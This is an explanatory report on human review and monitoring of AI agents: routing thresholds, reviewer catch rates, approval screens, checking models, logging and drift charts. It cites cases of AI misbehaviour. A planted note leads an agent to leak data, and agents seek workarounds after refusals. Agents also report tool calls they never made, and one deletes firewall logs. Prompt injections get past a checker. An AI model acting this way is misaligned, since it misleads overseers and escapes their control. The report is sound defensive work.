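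Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases from CliniCARE-Bench, a set of clinical audit tasks. In each case, an agent searches a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or report that the data are insufficient or the case is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage, which the researchers used to route cases for review.

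The researchers used 375 cases to choose a threshold for each system and tested it on the other 375. They assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of cases right.

Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. At the invented company's volume, that gap would mean 192 more reviews a week, or about 13 more hours of review time.

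The researchers attribute the gap to the quality of the routing signal. Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did, with discrimination scores of 0.681 and 0.601 respectively. Across all 16 systems, this score was almost unrelated to accuracy. An organisation that chose a tool by accuracy alone could therefore face much more review work than it expected.

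But the size of the gap depends heavily on the target. At a target of 71%, the two systems sent nearly the same share of cases to people (12.5% for GPT-5.4 and 12.0% for Sonnet 5), although GPT-5.4 did not pass the final test. At 80%, GPT-5.4 sent 59.2% and Sonnet 5 sent 41.6%.

Agents tend to use only a few confidence values, so a small increase in the target can force a large increase in review. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, used so few that it could meet the 76% target on the development cases only by sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus had a better routing signal than MiniMax M3 and the same accuracy, but it needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest available threshold was much stricter than necessary. The researchers therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

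The separate qualification set was also useful. GLM-5.2 needed review on only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because its lower bound of 72.5% was too low. Even perfect reviewers could not have made it pass at that threshold, because they would have seen too few cases. Across all the systems and targets tested, 95% of thresholds passed when the researchers chose them with a margin of five percentage points, compared with 46% without the margin.

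The researchers repeated the analysis with different assumptions about human accuracy. The average share of cases needing review was 38.9% with perfect reviewers, 53.0% with reviewers who were 90% accurate, and 76.3% with reviewers who were 80% accurate. At 80% accuracy, the chosen rule sent every case to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target.

Weaker reviewers affected some systems much more than others. For the 76% target, they raised Sonnet 5's share from 29.6% to 41.6% and GPT-5.4's from 39.2% to 68.8%. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best routing signal of the 16 systems, as measured by discrimination score, but its share still rose from 61.9% to 100%. The researchers also calculated the minimum reviewer accuracy at which each original threshold would still have passed, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

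### Weaknesses in the evidence

No clinician reviewed cases for the READY study, so its 90% success rate for review is an assumption, and the lower bounds do not account for uncertainty about it. Under this assumption, no routing rule in the study could achieve more than 90% reliability. An organisation that needs 97% therefore cannot use the study to work out how much review it would need.

The assumption is also likely to be too generous for difficult cases. A routing signal picks out cases that are hard for the agent, and many of them may be hard for people too. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' success may change with the threshold, but they use one figure throughout. If the invented company's agent struggles with people who hold two posts because the access rules are vague about them, staff would struggle too. The company should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy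 on the requests that the agent passes on, since their accuracy on ordinary requests could be much higher.

Stated confidence can also mislead. When the systems in the study answered that a case was medically ambiguous, they averaged 34% accuracy and about 80% confidence. When they answered "yes", they averaged 86% accuracy and 89% confidence. A confidence threshold for human review works only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones, and here confidence differed much less than accuracy between the two kinds of answer.

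A model's confidence is also more useful for some tasks than others. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4.1 mini's confidence was 90% or more for 14% of its errors on one benchmark and 94% of its errors on another. Many of the apparent errors on the second benchmark came from faulty labels, so the true figure may be lower. Still, reviewing only answers with confidence below 90% could catch most errors in one kind of work and miss most of them in another.

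A simpler rule based on the kind of case may work about as well. Chatrath and colleagues tried sending every "insufficient data" or "medically ambiguous" answer to a person, and using confidence to decide which of the other answers to send. This needed slightly less review on average (48.9% of cases against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The company could similarly have a person review every request from staff with two posts. But the rule would not adapt if the agent became good at those requests and started failing on others.

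Another approach is to adjust the threshold as reviewers find errors. Gibbs and colleagues propose a method in which people review everything below the threshold and a small random sample of the rest. Each error in the random sample raises the threshold, and each error among the low-scoring cases lowers it slightly. Over time, this keeps the share of the agent's errors that nobody reviews close to a chosen limit, even if the confidence scores are poor. In the company's example, nobody reviews 28 of the agent's 120 weekly errors, or about 23%.

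The method needs a steady supply of errors to learn from, and its guarantee is weak when errors are rare. It also assumes that reviewers are always right, so it addresses unreliable confidence but not reviewers' mistakes.

All the cases in the READY study also come from one kind of work, in which the best systems were right only about 76% of the time on their own. Access requests are simpler, and the agent's confidence could be either more useful or less useful for them. The study's procedure should transfer to other work better than its percentages.

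Like a single failure rate, the formula counts a wrong administrator role the same as a wrong standard role. The researchers' framework allows an organisation to add a separate limit on severe failures, but they did not test one. They repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of success, which also required the agent to investigate each case properly. The average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%, and two more systems could meet the 76% target only by sending every case to a person.

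Lonkar argues that critical errors should have their own limits, so that good results elsewhere cannot compensate for them. In financial documents, a missing minus sign matters much more than a misspelt word. The company should therefore apply the 97% target only to ordinary errors and keep its separate, stricter limit for administrator rights.

### Matching review to the staff available

The company's 600 weekly reviews come to 120 each working day, which would take eight hours of continuous checking. That is more than one full-time employee can do, allowing for breaks and other duties. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an organisation's capacity for review does not grow just because its agents produce more work.

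With reviewers who are 95% right, 40 hours of review a week prevent 62 wrong decisions, or one for every 39 minutes. The review is worthwhile if a typical wrong decision would lose the company more than 39 minutes of a reviewer's time is worth, counting the work of finding and correcting it and any harm done in the meantime. With reviewers who are 85% right, preventing each error takes about 20 hours, which would be hard to justify for standard roles.

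The company should also decide in advance what to do when more requests need review than staff can handle, for example when a large group of new employees starts. It could let requests wait, bring in more reviewers or lower the threshold for a while. Lowering the threshold keeps work moving but allows more errors through on a day when the agent may be receiving unusual requests. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop and pass the matter to a person in uncertain situations, which implies that doubtful requests should wait. In most cases, giving someone a standard role a day late does little harm, but the company may need a faster route for urgent work.

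## Making review catch errors

The invented company's review is worthwhile only if staff catch about two-thirds of the agent's 92 errors in the 600 requests they review each week, and wrongly change almost none of its 508 correct decisions. In recent studies, people who approved an agent's actions often did much worse than that. Better review screens, fewer requests to review and a second automatic check can all help, but they have drawbacks and errors of their own.

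### Why people approve bad output

Research on this problem is much older than AI agents. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (ignoring it when it would help). Researchers now use the term "automation bias" for the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises similar findings from computer security. A 2012 study found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions Android phones listed when they installed an app. In a 2010 field experiment, people habitually accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. More encouragingly, a 2013 study of browser warnings found that a warning's design strongly affected how well it worked.

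Approval prompts for agents may also lack the information a person needs to make the decision. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and some steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

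In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners described giving up on review because they were rushed, tired or overloaded with information. They also clicked through prompts that looked familiar. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that people trust an agent or that the agent is trustworthy.

Users can also approve an action with one click, but checking it often takes several minutes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

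Some reviewers make an effort but check the wrong thing. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output without producing the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

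### How many errors reviewers catch

Three experiments from 2026 measured this directly. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 agent actions, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe actions. Those who saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Those who used the fourth screen, which had the same facts as the log and also stated the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, approved 24.2%.

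Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the interval for the difference ran from 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. People became slightly more likely to refuse safe actions as the screens showed more information.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to a person. The model correctly referred all seven, but people approved 46% of them.

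Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but might have welcomed. Fewer than half in these two groups let it read private messages.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest catch rate, from a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

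The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code, and careful staff protecting their own systems would probably do better. Anthropic was also making the case for its own automatic checker. But the result is consistent with Anthropic's figures for ordinary use, in which people approve 97% of permission prompts.

| Study and arrangement | Reviewers | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused |
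|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect stated | 20 | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 60% | 6% |
| Yan, model filters first | 44 | 54% | 3% |
| Anthropic, one dangerous command per session | 1,053 | 14% | Not published |

False alarms can cancel out the benefit of catching errors. If the company's staff performed like the best group in the study by Hossain and colleagues, they would stop about 70 of the 92 errors but also refuse about 72 correct decisions. They would be right on 84.3% of the 600 requests, slightly below the 84.7% they would get by approving everything. With the short description, they would stop 41 errors, refuse 42 correct decisions and be right on 84.5%.

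The better screen improved overall accuracy in the experiment because half the actions were unsafe. At the company, only about 15% of reviewed requests are wrong. The screen would still be worth having for administrator rights, where a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal. For standard roles, staff need a way to look up or ask for a missing fact, so they don't have to refuse whenever they are unsure.

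### What happens when the volume grows

Laboratory studies can't show how review changes over months of heavier AI use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed with the help of AI.

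The company reached the goal after ten months. By then, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The remaining human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help were closed without any explicit review.

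He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of pull requests that the company merged (accepted into the code) stayed flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. However, neither figure can show that review still worked:

- **Merge rate.** A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate, so the figure would look healthy even if review had stopped catching errors.
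- **Revert rate.** Someone has to notice a defect before reversing the change. The share can also stay flat while the number of reversals grows, because the total is growing too.

Both measures also miss outages, security flaws and code that is hard to maintain, so He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

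The invented company could make the same mistake if it judged its reviewers by how many grants someone later withdrew, because a salesperson who wrongly receives a finance role may never mention it.

### Designing the approval

The first improvement is to ask people less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. This saves attention for decisions that need it, provided the rules settle most cases. A third group in Yan's study wrote their own rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 81% of them. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them, and blocked less than either of the other groups.

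Reviewers may also think more carefully when asked about a whole piece of work than when asked about each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some of those plans because they wanted a different one, not because the plans were dangerous.

When a person has to decide, the screen should state the exact effect and target of the action. For an administrator request, the company could show the name and job of the person who would get the role, the role itself, what it would let them do, and whether the access system holds their manager's approval. These facts should come straight from the company's records, because staff who read only the agent's summary will miss whatever the agent missed, such as a second post. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether anyone could undo the action.

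The system should then carry out exactly the action shown on the screen. If the role or recipient changes after approval, it should ask for approval again. The company also has to confirm that a refusal stops the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a review system can record a rejection and still leave the agent able to proceed.

Evidence should be quick to check, so that reviewers are less likely to click "approve" without checking it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the typical decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 seconds with the full log and 33 seconds with the combined effect. The combined-effect screen linked each statement to the events that supported it. The company could similarly link "manager approved" to the approval itself, and write "no approval found" where there was none.

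A convenient summary can make reviewers too trusting. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display that helped people find errors faster also gave them false confidence. The summary that Hossain and colleagues tested did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 of these unsafe actions whether they saw the summary or the log. A short diagram of the steps might work better, but the study did not test one.

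**Planted errors.** To measure how well its staff review, the company has to know which requests were wrongly decided. It can mix requests with a known wrong decision into the normal queue and count how many the staff catch. Anthropic's experiment worked this way.

Measuring reviewers' catch rate requires planting errors, because natural errors are often too rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example in which a normal sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one of them changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. If a company planted 100 errors over a few months and staff caught 75, the true catch rate would probably be between 66% and 82%.

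The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, because staff will soon recognise obvious fakes. If someone approves one, the access system should discard the grant so that it does no harm. The company should tell staff that it plants errors, and use the results to improve the process, not to punish individuals. It should also have a second person check some refusals, because planted errors don't measure how often reviewers refuse valid requests.

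**Limits on reviewing time.** The drop in catch rate after 50 prompts is a good reason to limit how much one person reviews. The company could split its 120 reviews a day among three people. At four minutes a review, each would spend two hours and 40 minutes reviewing, preferably in more than one sitting. The right limit for access requests is unknown, but the company could estimate it by comparing the catch rate for planted errors early and late in a shift.

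**Refusing should carry no penalty.** If a refusal means writing a justification, missing a target or annoying a colleague, reviewers have a reason to approve doubtful requests. The company should make refusing as easy as approving and should not judge them by how many requests they complete. Refusals should also disrupt the work as little as possible. When Claude Code's automatic checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person.

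That limit matters because agents tend to look for a workaround after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes. At the company, a refusal should therefore apply to the access itself, so that the agent cannot get the same access through a differently named role.

### Checking models as reviewers

A checking model misses some errors and raises some false alarms, as a human reviewer does, although it does not get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both kinds of mistake. Auto mode lets harmless actions such as reading files go ahead and sends riskier ones to the checking model. A quick first stage makes a cautious decision about whether to block the action. If it would block, a second stage reasons at more length and makes the final decision.

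| Arrangement | False alarms, on 10,000 real actions | Misses, on 52 real dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the study with 1,053 testers, the checker missed 11% of the planted commands, but those commands were more obviously dangerous, so the two figures do not show that it improved.

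The two arrangements would suit different uses. Suppose the company applied a checker with these rates to the 1,400 weekly requests that nobody reviews, which contain 28 errors. The first stage alone would catch 26 errors but delay about 117 correct decisions, while both stages together would catch 23 errors and delay five or six correct decisions. The rates would almost certainly differ for access requests, so the company would have to measure them on its own labelled cases.

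In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, asking an agent to "clean up" a pull request does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history. A checker at the company could make a similar mistake if a request included a claim that the head of IT had approved it.

To reduce this risk, Anthropic shows the checker only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent then cannot argue for a bad action, and planted text cannot reach the checker directly. However, the checker also loses context. If the company hid the "reason for request" field, its checker could not see a good reason for an unusual request.

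Attackers may still get through. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher soon afterwards reported attacks that worked in most of a small number of runs. A checking model is advisory, so it cannot replace the limit on administrator roles.

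### When two checks miss the same errors

Adding a second check helps less than its own catch rate suggests if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. The share of errors that gets past both is:

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, and 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of errors get through both. But if the second misses half of what the first missed, 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% get through, which is five times as many, even though each check still misses 10% of errors overall.

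Anthropic's study gives enough figures to work this out for people and its checker, because both judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human reviewers caught 14.6% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the reviewers' misses had been independent of the checker's, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. Adding the reviewers would therefore have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

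This calculation assumes that either check can stop an action. In Yan's second group, the model could only pass an action to a person, who could approve it, so both had to object before the system blocked anything. If the testers in Anthropic's study could have overruled the checker in the same way, the system would have blocked only the 137 commands that both caught, or 13%. People might look more carefully at flagged actions, but Yan's participants still approved nearly half of them. For its most serious cases, the company should let either check block a request, and require a second person to agree before anyone overrules the checker.

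Letting either of two checks block an action also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly stops 5% of good requests, together they could stop up to 10%.

To measure the overlap, the company can run both checks on the same set of known errors, without sharing verdicts between them, and calculate what share of the first check's misses the second also missed. The set needs to be large because only the first check's misses are informative. If the first check missed 10% of 200 known errors, there would be only 20 on which to measure the second. If the second missed ten of those, its true miss rate on such errors could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so between 3% and 7% of all errors might get past both.

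Agreement between two checks does not show that either one catches errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time.

Checks are less likely to miss the same errors if they work differently and use different information. A second model from the same provider, reading the same summary, adds little. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that needs no language model. It records which files came from which data and compares each action with the user's restrictions. It detected 89% of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 4% of harmless actions. But when some of the records were missing, its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%. At the company, a fixed rule comparing each role with the person's job would also differ from a model's review.

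### Whether human approval can remain the main safeguard

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people need to judge what an agent is doing while it works, because neither testing beforehand nor reviewing afterwards is enough. An agent can combine actions in too many ways for anyone to test them all in advance, and comprehensive testing is too expensive for most organisations. Reviewing finished output does not reliably catch errors, and by then some actions cannot be undone.

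There is evidence that people can catch errors under better conditions. A person stopped the malicious code in the AISI incident. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants almost always examined an agent's action when it asked them to confirm a step such as placing an order, although supervising the agent also narrowed their attention to the path it had chosen. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, giving reviewers better evidence more than halved unsafe approvals, so part of the failure that critics attribute to people comes from poor approval prompts.

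Opponents argue that human approval cannot keep up with the number of agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. If the invented company had ten agents like its first, it would need 400 hours of review a week, or at least ten full-time employees. Markus Nispel, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval can become a ritual that creates no real accountability. He proposes that people set an agent's boundaries and evaluate its results instead of approving each action.

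Anthropic reports that, among real-use sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the checker may not explain the difference. Nispel's employer and Anthropic also benefit commercially when customers automate more.

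The opponents are right about routine actions. People approve nearly all of them, catch fewer errors as the prompts accumulate, and cannot review several times as much work without paying less attention to each item. The opponents' case is much weaker for rare actions with serious consequences. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. None of these experiments tested trained staff who, like the company's administrators, make a few well-documented approval decisions a day and rarely see a bad request. The company should keep a person in charge of administrator approvals, plant errors among them to find out whether the review works, and rely on hard limits and automatic checks for most other actions.

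## Monitoring a tool in use

A person decides every administrator request at the invented company, but 1,400 of the agent's other decisions still stand each week without review. About 28 of them are wrong, and a model update or a change in what staff ask for could raise that number without anyone noticing. Monitoring should estimate how often the tool fails, detect changes in that rate, and catch harmful actions soon enough to stop them. Each of these tasks needs a different method, but all depend on good records.

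### What to record for each action

OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the work, which agent did it and for what task, the tool action and its destination, any approvals or refusals, and what changed as a result. The company should add the model version, because otherwise it could not tell whether a rise in errors began with an upgrade. An entry might look like this:

| Record | Invented example |
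|---|---|
| Who asked | Employee 4471, through the staff portal |
| Agent and model version | Access agent, configuration 12, with the provider's version number |
| Task | Request 88213, for read access to the sales forecasts |
| Tool call and target | "Grant role": forecast reader, for employee 4471 |
| Approval | None needed for this role |
| Resulting change | Role added at 10:42, according to the access system |

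The tool call and the resulting change need separate log entries because they can differ. An agent's attempt to grant administrator rights is a warning to investigate if the access system refuses it, and an emergency if it succeeds. All entries about a request should carry the same request number so that an investigator can follow the request across systems.

The gateway that checks an agent's permissions can show what the agent attempted and under whose authority. The machine running the agent can show what state the agent was in at the time. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, can help explain why the agent acted.

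ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents' long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, much of them repetitive, which makes useful information harder to find. A short structured entry for each tool call avoids most of this problem, and the company can store the full text separately.

### Checking the agent's account

The record of what changed should come from the access system, not the agent, because a model can report an action that it never took. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) reports 99 of these "phantom" tool calls in 10,000 turns of finance and healthcare work, or about 1% of turns. That rate shouldn't be expected in use, since about 42% of the turns had some defect and the set may have been built to contain many failures.

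An unreported action by the agent would be worse for security, and only the affected system's log would show it. Logs are only useful as a check if the agent cannot alter them. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies therefore recommend giving agents no write access to logs, and using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system records.

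Every night, the company could check that each grant made by the agent's account matches a request the agent handled, and that each grant the agent reports appears in the access system. This check needs no AI and covers every decision, but it cannot show whether a grant was right.

The access system's log is not enough by itself either, because it does not show why the agent granted access. An investigator also needs the text the agent read.

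### The privacy cost of storing prompts

That text can be sensitive. An employee might explain that they need a role because a named colleague is on sick leave, and storing the prompt puts that detail in a log that security staff, and possibly a monitoring vendor, can read. The log also becomes a target for attackers. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which tests failure detectors on public data, notes that running one on real users' logs would require data-protection measures, including people's rights to see and delete their data.

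Storing too little data, or restricting access to it too tightly, also causes problems. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls limited when engineers could look at users' conversations. These limits protected users but kept engineers from the conversations they needed to find the bugs.

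OpenAI suggests keeping the details of each decision but as little of the surrounding content as possible. The invented company might keep its structured entries for a year but the full text for only 30 days, unless a request is part of an audit or investigation. It could also log who opens the text and why.

### Estimating the failure rate

An audit sample is a set of past cases that the company picks at random for people to check. Each week, staff check 200 of the 1,400 decisions that stood without review. At four minutes each, this takes a little over 13 hours, on top of the 40 hours they already spend on review.

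At the usual failure rate of 2%, they expect to find 4 errors in a week's sample of 200 decisions. This gives only a rough estimate, because 4 errors are compatible with a true rate from about 0.8% to 5%. Combining four weeks, with 16 errors in 800 decisions, narrows the range to between 1.2% and 3.2%, or 17 to 45 wrong decisions a week. Combining weeks makes sense only if the tool and the work have stayed the same.

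The sample has to be random and should include refusals as well as grants. Checking only the decisions that look doubtful would miss the errors that nobody suspects. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about "AI judges", models that grade medical notes and advice written by other models. A judge cannot refer a failure that it does not detect, so clinicians also need to review a random share of the cases it passed. Extra checks on high-risk cases are useful, but the company should count them separately.

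Auditors should reach their own answer before they see the agent's. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readings in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. The company could show auditors the request and the person's records, ask which roles the person should have, and only then compare their answer with the agent's decision.

A checking model could audit all 1,400 decisions at much lower cost, but it can agree with human reviewers on most decisions and still miss the unsafe ones. In a constructed example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a checking model disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes, missing five unsafe notes and raising five false alarms. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, it has caught 45 of them, but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none. Its agreement with the clinicians is 90% in both cases. At the invented company,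 a checking model that approved everything would agree with accurate auditors on 98% of decisions.

A checking model's verdicts can also depend heavily on its instructions. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial tools for writing medical notes, in which changing only the checking model's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The company can use a checking model to look for more errors, but it still needs the human-reviewed sample to know how many the model misses.

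### Noticing a change

For the second job, the company needs a rule for deciding when a week has too many errors to be explained by chance. Suppose it sets an alarm to go off whenever the sample contains 8 or more errors. If the true error rate is still 2%, this happens by chance in about 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year. If the rate rises to 5%, the sample contains 10 errors on average and the alarm goes off in nearly 80% of weeks. The company would then have about a 95% chance of noticing the increase within two weeks.

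A smaller sample saves time but makes the alarm much weaker:

| Decisions checked a week | Staff time | Errors that sound the alarm | False alarms at 2% | Weeks in which it catches a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 hours | 8 | 5% | 79% |
| 100 | 7 hours | 5 | 5% | 56% |
| 50 | 3 hours | 3 | 8% | 46% |
| 50 | 3 hours | 4 | 2% | 24% |

Plotting the weekly counts gives a control chart, a graph with one line at the usual level (here, 4 errors) and another at the alarm limit (8). Its main use is to stop people from reacting to noise. For example, a manager who sees the count go from 3 one week to 6 the next can tell from the chart that the jump is ordinary and leave the agent's instructions as they are. If the count reaches the limit, there is reason to look for a cause.

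This kind of chart is slow to show a small, lasting rise. If the failure rate went from 2% to 3%, the company would make 14 more wrong decisions a week, but the alarm would sound in only about a quarter of weeks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart handles this better because it adds up small excesses from week to week. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page and gives a formula which, for the company, could be:

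new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's errors − 5)

The 5 is the usual 4 errors plus an allowance of 1, so the total tends to fall back to zero in normal weeks. Suppose the company sounds the alarm when the total reaches 5, and the next five weekly samples contain 4, 6, 7, 5 and 7 errors. The totals are 0, 1, 3, 3 and 5, so the alarm sounds in the fifth week, although no single week reached 8 errors.

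With these settings, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about once every 43 weeks and takes about five weeks, on average, to detect a rise to 3%. A weekly limit of 9 errors would give false alarms about as rarely but would take nearly seven weeks to detect the same rise. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect when medical AI gets worse, recommends CUSUM for subtle, gradual changes. The company could run both charts on the same sample, using the CUSUM chart to detect slow drift and the other to detect sudden jumps, though this would produce a few more false alarms.

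Neither chart shows what has changed. The agent may have become worse, staff may be sending harder requests, or the auditors may have become stricter. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of labelled cases alongside fresh ones. The company could rerun the agent on its old test requests and have auditors recheck some old decisions without seeing the earlier verdicts. If both checks give the same results as before, the requests have probably changed. If the agent has become worse, the company should reduce what it may do alone.

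### Catching a harmful action in time

The audit sample can reveal a harmful action only if it includes that action, and then only days later. To stop harmful actions, the company needs software that checks each tool call as the agent makes it. Detecting the harmful calls is difficult because nearly all calls are harmless.

Suppose the agent makes 20,000 tool calls a week, ten for each request, and 10 of them are harmful, such as sending a requester someone else's personnel details. A detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

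- Of the 10 harmful calls, it flags 9.
- Of the 19,990 harmless calls, it flags about 200.

Although the detector sounds very accurate, only 9 of its roughly 209 alerts are real, or about one in 23. Making it more sensitive would hardly help, since catching every harmful call would add only one true alert. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but for half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about 0.045% of harmless calls. Even at the rates Anthropic measured for its two-stage checking model (0.4% false alarms and 17% misses), the detector would produce about 80 false alerts and 8 true ones.

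An easier improvement is to examine only the calls that change access or send a message, since most of the agent's calls just look something up. If there are 2,000 such calls a week and they include all 10 harmful ones, the original detector would give about 20 false alerts and 9 true ones, so nearly a third of alerts would be real. The company would miss any harm done by reading alone, so it would need a separate limit on what the agent can read.

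Automatically blocking every flagged call would stop 9 harmful calls and about 200 legitimate ones, which could disrupt up to a tenth of the week's requests. Holding flagged access requests for human review would usually delay them only briefly, but if an agent is repairing a live system during an outage, the same delay might do more harm than the flagged call. In either case, the detector still misses one harmful call a week.

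The alternative is to let the call go ahead and alert someone. This works only if that person can act before the harm is done. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to stop it. Alerts are more useful when harm builds up slowly or can be reversed. For example, if someone is given the wrong standard role, an administrator may be able to withdraw it before that person opens the folder.

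Reading 209 alerts a week at 15 minutes each would take about 52 hours, which is more than one full-time job even before the company covers nights and weekends. A person who has just dismissed 20 false alerts is also likely to give the next one less attention.

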